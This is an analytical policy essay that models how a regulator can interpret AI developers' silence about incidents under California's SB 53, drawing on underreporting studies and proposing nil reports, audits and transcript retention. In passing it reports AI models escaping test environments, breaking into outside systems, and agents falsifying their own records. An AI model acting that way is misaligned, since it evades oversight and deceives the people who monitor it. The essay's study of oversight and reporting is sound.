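If the regulator knew that the developer reported incidents diligently, one year without reports would lower the probability of "risky" from 50% to about 23%, and a second would lower it to about 8%. The same lack of reports would move this regulator's view more than twice as far as that of a regulator who didn't know how diligently the developer reports.

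### Incidents that nobody reported

A regulator may care less about the developer's type than about whether there is an incident it hasn't heard of. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) addresses a problem with the same structure. American colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported to them each year. In data on 1,973 colleges from 2014 to 2019, 42% of the annual records showed zero, and 22% of the colleges showed zero in every year. Size alone didn't explain the zeros, since some colleges with as many as 36,000 students had them.

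In the model, reported and unreported incidents are separate streams, with reported incidents arriving at rate × r and unreported ones at rate × (1 − r). The chance of at least one unreported incident in a year is therefore 1 − e^(−rate × (1 − r)). That is about 10% for a safe and diligent developer, 36% for a safe and lax one, 33% for a risky and diligent one, and 83% for a risky and lax one.

Before the regulator checks for reports, the chance that the developer had any incident during the year is about 63%. A year without reports lowers that to about 44%, which is mildly reassuring. But it also raises the chance of an unreported incident from 41% to 44%, because it makes it more likely that the developer is lax.

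If the developer had filed exactly one report, the regulator should think it more likely to be risky (61%) and much less likely to be lax (26%). The chance that it also had an unreported incident would be about 36%, lower than if it had filed none. On these figures, a regulator looking for unreported incidents should question a developer that filed nothing before one that filed a single report.

### Does a longer silence settle it?

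After five years without a report, the probability of "risky" is about 29% and the probability of "lax" is about 89%. After ten, they are 18% and 98%. The chance of an unreported incident in the latest year barely changes over the decade, at 44% after one year, 47% after five and 44% after ten. The regulator grows more confident that the developer is safe, but also that no report would arrive even if an incident occurred, and these two effects roughly cancel.

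Even the slow drift towards "safe" depends on assuming only four types of developer. A developer with 2 incidents a year and an r of 0.2 would file an average of 0.4 reports a year, the same as the safe and diligent developer, so no period of silence could distinguish them. Bradshaw and Blei explain that the number of reports can determine rate × r but not either factor, however much data there is. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) likewise concludes that separating the factors requires extra information.

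Bradshaw and Blei estimated reporting rates using a national survey that asks people about crimes, including those they never reported to the police. The estimated rates differed widely between two colleges with similar counts in 2019. Randolph College had 4 reports and a rate of 53%, while the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had 5 reports and a rate of 14%. No comparable survey exists for AI incidents.

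Another kind of extra information is a second report of the same event. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and potholes in Chicago. Few reports from a neighbourhood could mean few problems or reluctant residents. But once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, and the speed of further reports shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report problems. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as residents of others.

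A regulator could treat an incident it hears about from someone else in a similar way. Suppose outsiders notice only a small share of incidents, and during a silent year one of them gives OES a reliable tip about an incident the developer should have reported. That tip would change the regulator's view more than ten years of silence would. The probability of "risky" would be about 76% instead of 39%, and the probability of "lax" about 93% instead of 67%.

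### Why the reassurance has a ceiling

Epidemiologists must decide how much to trust a long run of negative results when they declare a country free of a disease. Australia looks for polio by having doctors report children with sudden limp paralysis and send stool samples for testing. Most infections cause no paralysis, and in 2000–2005 laboratories received adequate samples for only 29% of reported cases, against a target of 80%. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) estimated that the system had an 8.2% chance per month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 was infected, and a 0.9% chance if one in a million was.

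The Australian polio estimate started from 50%, as the four-type model does. After five years without a positive result, the probability that Australia was free of polio was 96.9% if "free" meant fewer than one infection per 100,000 people, but only 56.5% if it meant fewer than one per million. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, call the chosen level the "design prevalence" and explain that absolute proof of freedom is impossible. A regulator of AI should likewise say which incident rate it thinks silence has made unlikely, because silence from a diligent developer is good evidence against a rate of two incidents a year but poor evidence against one every ten years.

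At the higher prevalence, the probability of freedom from the virus was 97.8% after ten years of negative results and still 97.8% after twenty, because a traveller could bring the virus back at any time. Old results gradually lose their value, and eventually each new one only makes up for that loss.

AI developers also change, probably faster than Australia's exposure to polio. Suppose a safe developer has a 20% chance each year of becoming risky, perhaps because it has trained a much more capable model. Even if the regulator knows the developer is diligent, the probability that it is risky stops falling at about 11%. If developers never changed, five years without a report would bring that probability below 1%. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as AI improves, which is a reason to put little weight on an absence of reports from two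 or three model generations ago.

### Which inputs matter most?

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest. The probability of "risky" starts at 50% in every row. The probability of "lax" also starts at 50%, except in the row where most developers are diligent.

| Assumption | "Risky" after one silent year | "Lax" after one silent year |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 39% | 67% |
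| Diligent developers report 95% of incidents, not 80% | 38% | 70% |
| Lax developers report 40%, not 10% | 30% | 59% |
| 80% of developers are diligent, not 50% | 31% | 34% |
| Risky developers have 5 incidents a year, not 2 | 28% | 69% |
| All incidents are ten times rarer | 48% | 52% |

When no reports arrive, most of the regulator's remaining doubt concerns developers that are lax about reporting. Raising the worst reporters' rate from 10% to 40% therefore reduces that doubt much more than improving reporting by already diligent developers, which makes almost no difference.

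The last row may be closest to California's position, because the law defines critical safety incidents so narrowly. If even risky developers have one only every five years, the regulator should expect a year without reports from any developer. Even if the regulator knew that the developer was diligent, a silent year would lower the probability that it is risky only to 47%.

Another assumption of the model, that riskiness and lax reporting are unrelated, is doubtful. A company that skimps on containment may also skimp on monitoring. If 90% of risky developers were lax and 90% of safe ones were diligent, one silent year would *raise* the probability that a developer is risky from 50% to about 52%. The probability that an incident happened that year would still fall, as the updating rule requires. A regulator that suspects such a link shouldn't treat silence as reassurance about a company's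 general standards.

Incidents may also arrive unevenly. A shared cause, such as a contractor's error, can produce several at once, followed by a long period with none. If a risky developer has four incidents every other year instead of two every year, its average is the same, but half of its years are free of incidents. A year without reports from a developer known to be diligent would then lower the probability that it is risky only to 43%, not 23%. The starting probability can also change, most obviously when a rival reports an incident.

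### What the calculation leaves out

The model counts a near miss the same as a disaster, so its estimate of about 0.8 unreported incidents on average after a year without reports doesn't measure how serious they are. The unreported incidents could be milder than average, because deaths and visible damage are hard to conceal. They could also be worse, as the study of cyberattacks on listed American companies suggested, because a company has more to lose by admitting to a serious one.

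It also does not cover events below the reporting threshold, for which r is close to 0. There may be many of these. In November 2026, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Pho reported that, on the state's reading, even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. A regulator would need a separate rate and a separate r for such events.

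New kinds of failure are even harder to judge, because a regulator can only guess at their rate from past incidents of other kinds, and a developer's monitoring may not cover them. Anthropic's monitoring before July 2026 largely overlooked tests run by outside firms. A regulator who knew that the company was generally diligent could have used an r of 0.8, which would have been much too high for the one kind of incident that was happening.

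Bradshaw and Blei tested their model on a fifth of the records, which they had set aside, and it predicted them well. That tested its predictions of reports, but they couldn't directly check its estimates of unreported assaults because they had no complete count of assaults. OES would have the same difficulty with incidents.

### When to ask

A regulator doesn't need to be sure that a developer is hiding something before it asks a question. It should inquire when

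chance of a hidden incident × harm that an inquiry would avert > cost of asking

"Hidden" here includes incidents that the developer itself hasn't noticed. An inquiry usually averts much less harm than an incident could cause, because it may find nothing and the fault may never cause trouble again. Suppose a letter asking a developer how it looks for incidents would uncover one in five hidden incidents, and each undiscovered fault has a 25% chance of causing $10 million of damage later, which finding it would prevent. The letter then averts an average of $500,000 of harm for each hidden incident. After one year without reports, when the chance of a hidden incident is 44%, the letter is worth about $220,000. If it costs $50,000, counting the developer's time as well as the regulator's, the regulator should send it. At that cost, the letter is worth sending whenever the chance of a hidden incident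 is above 10%.

A full investigation might find four in five hidden incidents and cost $800,000. On the same assumptions, it is better than the letter only when the chance of a hidden incident is above 50%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out similar reasoning for doctors, who should leave a patient alone when disease is unlikely enough, treat without further tests when it is likely enough, and test only in between. The silent developer's 44% chance of a hidden incident falls in the corresponding middle range, where the letter is the better choice.

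The developer's answer to the letter can settle whether the regulator should investigate. If the developer shows that it is diligent, the chance of a hidden incident falls from 44% to about 15%, and an investigation would be a waste of money. If it turns out to be lax, the chance rises to about 58%, enough to justify one. A regulator gains less from questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does next.

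Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already asks questions of this kind. Financial firms must look for and report suspected market abuse, such as insider dealing, and the FCA periodically sends them questionnaires and visits some of them. *Market Watch 69* (2022) describes firms with comprehensive systems and others with "little or no monitoring". A small number looked for insider dealing only in the 24 hours before inside information became public, although people may have had it for longer. In a few cases, a British compliance team relied on monitoring by another part of its corporate group and barely understood it. After the FCA asked, the team investigated and found that the monitoring didn't work for the British business. Those firms could have reported nothing in good faith, and asking about their monitoring was enough to reveal why.

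A regulator can use the same rule to decide when to stop asking. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues considered how many years people should keep searching for an invasive plant after they last saw one. They argued for stopping when the expected cost of looking exceeds the expected benefit, rather than following the usual practice of stopping at an arbitrary confidence level, such as a 5% chance that the plant is still there. For the developer known to be diligent, the chance of a hidden incident in the latest year drops below the 10% threshold for sending the letter after four years without reports. But if the developer might become risky as it trains new models, the chance never falls below about 12%, so an annual letter is still worth sending.

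### Neither a clean record nor a confession

The rule guards against two mistakes. One is to treat an empty file as proof that no incidents occurred, which assumes that r is 1. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that the data can't rule out complete reporting unless the analyst adds other assumptions. A regulator who made this mistake in the four-type model would put the chance of a hidden incident at 0 instead of 44%, and would never send the letter.

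The opposite mistake is to treat silence as proof of guilt. After one silent year, there is still a 56% chance that the developer had no incident, and if it did have one, it may not have noticed it or may have sincerely judged it not reportable. England's hospital regulator, the CQC, learned to be careful with similar warning signs when it used data to sort hospital trusts into risk bands before inspecting them. In the first 18 inspections, hospitals in the highest band tended to give poorer care. But the data had also placed Nottingham University Hospitals in a higher band in 2013, and the inspection reassured the regulator about its care. The chief inspector, Mike Richards, said that indicators "are not judgements of quality".

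The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, treats missing or unusually good records as grounds for inspection. Under its *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), OSHA inspects workplaces with high or rising injury rates. It also inspects a random sample of workplaces with low rates, to check that their figures are reliable, and another of workplaces that failed to submit the required annual form. According to OSHA, a rate "markedly below industry averages" can be enough to put a workplace on the inspection list.

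Because workplaces are selected at random, an inspection implies no accusation, and the agency can use the results to judge how far to trust low figures in general. Sampling workplaces that sent nothing is also meant to stop employers from withholding the form to avoid an inspection. Those employers have already broken a rule, because the form is due every year. An AI developer that files nothing under SB 53 may have complied fully, so it is more like the low-rate workplaces, and OES would have to treat any inquiry as a check on the data.

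## How can a regulator make silence more informative?

Writing to a silent developer helps a regulator interpret that developer's silence, but changing the rules could make every developer's silence easier to interpret. New rules could improve how reliably developers detect incidents (d), judge them reportable (j) or file reports (f). Because r is the product of the three, improving one link alone achieves little. The table starts with the weak-chain developer from the earlier example and a prior of 50%, and the improvements it shows are illustrative.

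| Change | d | j | f | r | Probability of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 45% |
| Better filing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 44% |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 42% |
| Better judgement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 38% |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 24% |

The improvements lower the estimate by about 1, 3 and 7 points separately, but by about 21 points together. A legislature that only raised the fine for not filing would address the factor that matters least for this developer.

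### Keeping records and reading them

Anthropic was able to search for missed incidents in July 2026 because it had kept its transcripts. The earliest break-in dated from April, so a company that deleted transcripts after 60 days would have had no record of it. A law could require developers to keep transcripts for a minimum period, such as two years. Developers would have to pay for storage and protect an archive that shows where their models and defences are weak. The duty would also have to cover testing contractors, which may hold records that the developer doesn't. Since METR found that agents sometimes falsified their own records, developers should keep at least one copy where their models can't alter it.

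Someone also has to read the transcripts, so a rule could require a retrospective review every six months. The cost would depend on how closely the reviewers read. METR's investigators used roughly $300 in model credits per transcript, and at that rate, reading every run in Anthropic's review would have cost more than $40 million. A workable rule would let developers run a cheap search for specified events, such as a model reaching an outside system, and closely read only the transcripts the search turned up. The search would miss any kind of incident nobody had thought to specify.

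A mandatory review stops companies from choosing not to look for problems, but only if the rule sets a minimum standard. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only from a company's risk assessment, and nothing specifies how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. That would make silence weaker evidence, because OES couldn't tell which companies hadn't reported.

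In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, while training and evaluating them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert told the reporter that the amendment might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a smaller company might not be able to bear.

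The proposal could be a good one even if it serves OpenAI's interests, because it targets the testing incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to recognise. But OpenAI's tools had raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so a monitoring rule would also have to specify who follows up an alert and how quickly. California could spare smaller developers the cost by exempting them, but their silence would remain weak evidence, as it is now.

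### Audits

Independent auditors could check whether developers carry out their reviews. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Two new California laws could support something similar, according to the state's governor. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

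How much an audit raises r depends on what the auditor looks at. An auditor who checks only that a developer follows its published safety framework may never open a transcript. One whose terms exclude certain months or tests, as OpenAI's terms did for METR, won't find incidents in those months or tests. Auditors who earn most of their income from a few AI companies may also be reluctant to find problems. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

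There may not be enough auditors either. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this concern about a proposed federal scheme in which a government centre would evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the check would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time. An audit law that let developers go ahead when auditors were late would have the same weakness.

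### Leaving less to the developer's judgement

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it made its definition of "crash" broad and objective to limit subjective judgement. Any physical impact with another road user or with property counts if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A press report, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint gives the company "notice" of a crash, so the reporting deadline starts to run even if the company hasn't verified the facts.

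An AI law could use an equally plain trigger, such as a model gaining access to an outside organisation's system without permission. Nobody would have to decide whether the model was being deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The break-ins at Hugging Face and those that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced would all have qualified. If the deadline for notice worked as it does for cars, Google's would have started in late July, when Irregular told it about the problem, rather than when Google finished deciding what the event meant.

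Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to the theft of a model and to loss of control, even if no one is harmed. Deception alone could still trigger a report, but it wouldn't be required. They argue that a wide definition is reasonable as long as the reports are short, and that states can keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

Near misses are harder to define. NHTSA refused to require reports of them, or of cases where the automation avoided an impact, because of the extra burden. An AI developer whose safeguards block thousands of forbidden actions a week couldn't usefully report each one to OES, but it could send a count for each category. Large developers in California already send OES regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and these could include the counts. OES could then distinguish a developer that reported no critical safety incidents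 but 80 losses of control from one that reported none of either.

Any definition will need changing as models change, so Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies a narrow power to update it by rule. SB 53 lets OES adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal reporting standards, but that power doesn't extend to redefining a critical safety incident. NHTSA has amended its order three times since June 2021 without a new statute. But rule-making can stall, as it has under the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents.

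Each change to the reporting rules also makes it harder to compare a company's silence before and after the change. Since June 2025, NHTSA has not required companies to report some minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated one and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, so a company that has filed fewer reports since then may be having just as many crashes.

### Penalties, leniency and tips

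Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report fully and truthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation exceeds SB 53's $1 million limit after 36 days and reaches about $10 million after a year. If hiding an AI incident carried the same daily penalty and had a 5% chance of being discovered after a year, the expected penalty would be about $500,000, compared with $50,000 under SB 53's current maximum.

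A daily penalty can discourage late reports, because the longer a developer has hidden an incident, the more it owes if it admits it. The state would need to pair the penalty with the kind of leniency that Kaplow and Shavell recommend, for developers that come forward before anyone exposes them. Arnold and Llerena point out that, at present, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that don't cooperate.

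Employees can raise the chance that a hidden incident is discovered, but SB 53 protects only some of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Suppose 30 employees know about a hidden incident, and each one the law protects has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, while the rest stay silent. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 40% if the law protects ten of them and 79% if it protects all 30. Wider protection would probably also bring more mistaken tips, which the Attorney General's office would have to sort through.

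A regulator can also learn about incidents from outsiders. OES already accepts reports from the public, though it doesn't have to review them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models. They must also give users and other third parties a clear way to report such incidents to them.

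Outside reports would also help OES estimate r. If outsiders told OES about ten reportable incidents over several years, and developers had already filed reports on six of them, r would be roughly 0.6 for incidents that outsiders can see. r is probably lower for incidents that stay inside the company. NHTSA similarly checks companies' filings against police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints.

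### Nil reports

A regulator can require nil reports, which state that no reportable incident occurred in a given period. A developer that has hidden an incident must then either report it or make a false statement, instead of staying silent.

Under its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), NHTSA used to require a company with nothing new to submit for a month to file a "No New or Updated Incident Report" by the 15th of the next month. Read literally, this requirement was narrower than the report's name suggests. The company confirmed that it had no updates to earlier reports and no minor crashes involving automated driving systems. The requirement didn't mention fatal and other serious crashes, which had their own deadlines of one or five days. A company that made only driver-assistance systems was therefore confirming little more than that it had no updates.

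The 2025 amendment abolished the nil report from June 16 of that year to reduce paperwork. NHTSA estimates that companies had spent 5,639 hours a year on the work the amendment eliminated. Even if nil reports accounted for all of those hours, each of the roughly 114 companies spent, on average, about four hours a month on them.

Nil reports would be more useful to OES than they were to NHTSA, which could stop requiring them without losing much. NHTSA expects driver-assistance companies to file an average of 86 crash reports each per year, so it would probably notice if a large company stopped. It also publishes most of the data every month, and crashes usually have witnesses. OES, by contrast, would expect no reports from most developers in most years. It has no equivalent of police records to check reports against, and it keeps the reports it receives confidential.

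The statement would be more useful if it described what the developer searched, for which dates and by what method, and listed the serious events that the developer considered and judged not reportable. OES could check each of those claims later, and the list would show how the developer interprets the definition. An honest developer can't know that "no critical safety incident occurred." The weaker wording, "we are aware of no critical safety incident," is easy to sign, especially for a company that hasn't looked for incidents.

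In the earlier example of 100 developers, 92 were silent. Ten of those had an incident they didn't know about, and two were hiding one. If the state required developers to certify only that they knew of no incidents, the ten would sign in good faith. Even if one of the other two reported its incident, the chance that a developer with a nil report had an incident would be about 12%, compared with 13% before. If the certificate also required a search, and half of the ten found their incidents and four of those five reported them, the chance would fall to about 8%.

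A false certificate also increases the possible penalty for hiding an incident. If a court counted each one as a separate violation of SB 53, a developer that hid an incident and then signed four quarterly certificates would risk $5 million instead of $1 million. But the threat works only if somebody might discover the lie, so the regulator needs to back nil reports with audits or random inspections. The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a developer that searched honestly and missed something, but it might also protect one that barely searched, unless the law set a standard for the search.

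OES would also need to know which companies owe a nil report. NHTSA serves its order on named companies, currently 106, so it could see whose monthly report was missing. California has no such list. New York will have one for large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would create a public federal registry.

Publishing the certificates would show which developers had filed nil reports. Readers could then work out which ones had reported an incident, so those reports would no longer be confidential. OES could safely publish whether each developer had filed a report of either kind on time.

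### Asking rivals the same question

When one developer reports an incident, a regulator can ask every comparable developer, without waiting for the next certificate, whether it has searched for the same thing, how it searched, over what dates, and what it found. If the regulator asked only "has this happened to you?", a developer that hadn't looked could honestly answer no.

Because the regulator describes the event in its question, the developer doesn't have to judge whether it meets the legal definition, so the chain no longer includes j. For example, one client of a faulty testing contractor had an estimated 80% chance of an incident after two other clients reported. If the question led this client to detect 95% of such incidents and it answered truthfully 95% of the time, a "no" would lower the estimate to about 28%, whereas silence alone, with an r of 0.3, lowered it only to 74%.

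A question like this could have brought out some of the facts sooner in the summer of 2026. Anthropic identified its three incidents within two days of starting to look, so two weeks seems a fair deadline. If a regulator had written to other developers on July 31, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Google's answer would have been due on August 14, five weeks before it publicly confirmed the break-ins.

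The regulator needs the power to compel an answer. Federal law allows NHTSA to require "answers to specific questions", and Arnold and Llerena want agencies that receive AI incident reports to have investigative powers too. The letter would have to describe the fault well enough for other developers to search for it, without identifying the company that reported it or giving an attacker useful details. It would not help with an incident that nobody has reported yet.

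### The case against asking for more

Each of these measures takes time from people who could be fixing problems. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours. It rejected independent verification partly because of the burden and partly because it would delay reports. An AI incident would take far longer to describe than most crashes. Arnold and Llerena propose asking for a bare notice while the developer is still containing the incident and for the details afterwards. NHTSA's concern about delay also applies less to an audit done months after the report.

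Reports can also create a security risk, because a state database of unrepaired weaknesses in frontier models would attract thieves. OES could reduce this risk by leaving technical details with the developer and inspecting them there. A certificate that describes a search and lists a few events would be much less useful to an attacker than a full incident report, but it would still need protection.

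The objection with the best theoretical support is that regulators would receive a flood of trivial reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government and are fined if they fail to report money laundering. When the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, and investigators find it harder to pick out the important ones. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

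Suppose AI developers detect 40 odd events in a year, four of which point to serious danger, and OES has the staff to investigate eight. If developers report only the eight that worry them most, and three of those are dangerous, OES finds all three. If a heavier fine makes them report all 40 in the same bland language, so OES picks eight at random, it finds fewer than one dangerous event on average. Silence would be more informative, because a developer that reported nothing would have detected nothing, but OES would learn less from the reports.

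OES has a better chance of coping than a bank regulator does, because it deals with only a handful of companies and can call them. It could ask developers to rank their own reports by seriousness and put doubtful cases under a separate heading, as the SEC did with cyber incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that confusing them can produce schemes "too broad to be actionable". A count of near misses helps a regulator judge risk over a year but doesn't help anyone respond to an emergency in progress.

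### What California may do next

The recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18, 2026 would affect all three links. They would expand incident reporting and have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. They would also require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This could improve detection if the testers look for past incidents as well as future risks. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

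Two other reports that autumn were more cautious about how much the state should prescribe. In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November, want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how to sort incident information as one of the state's main design choices, and they are right to worry about this if reporting is about to expand. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined OES.

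Congress may also require incident reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require them within 72 hours, as New York's law does. The bill was not law as of December 4, 2026, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026).

California could move sooner, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The main recommendations in Newsom's announcement don't include nil reports or a power to ask developers about a rival's incident. Adding both would cost the state little.
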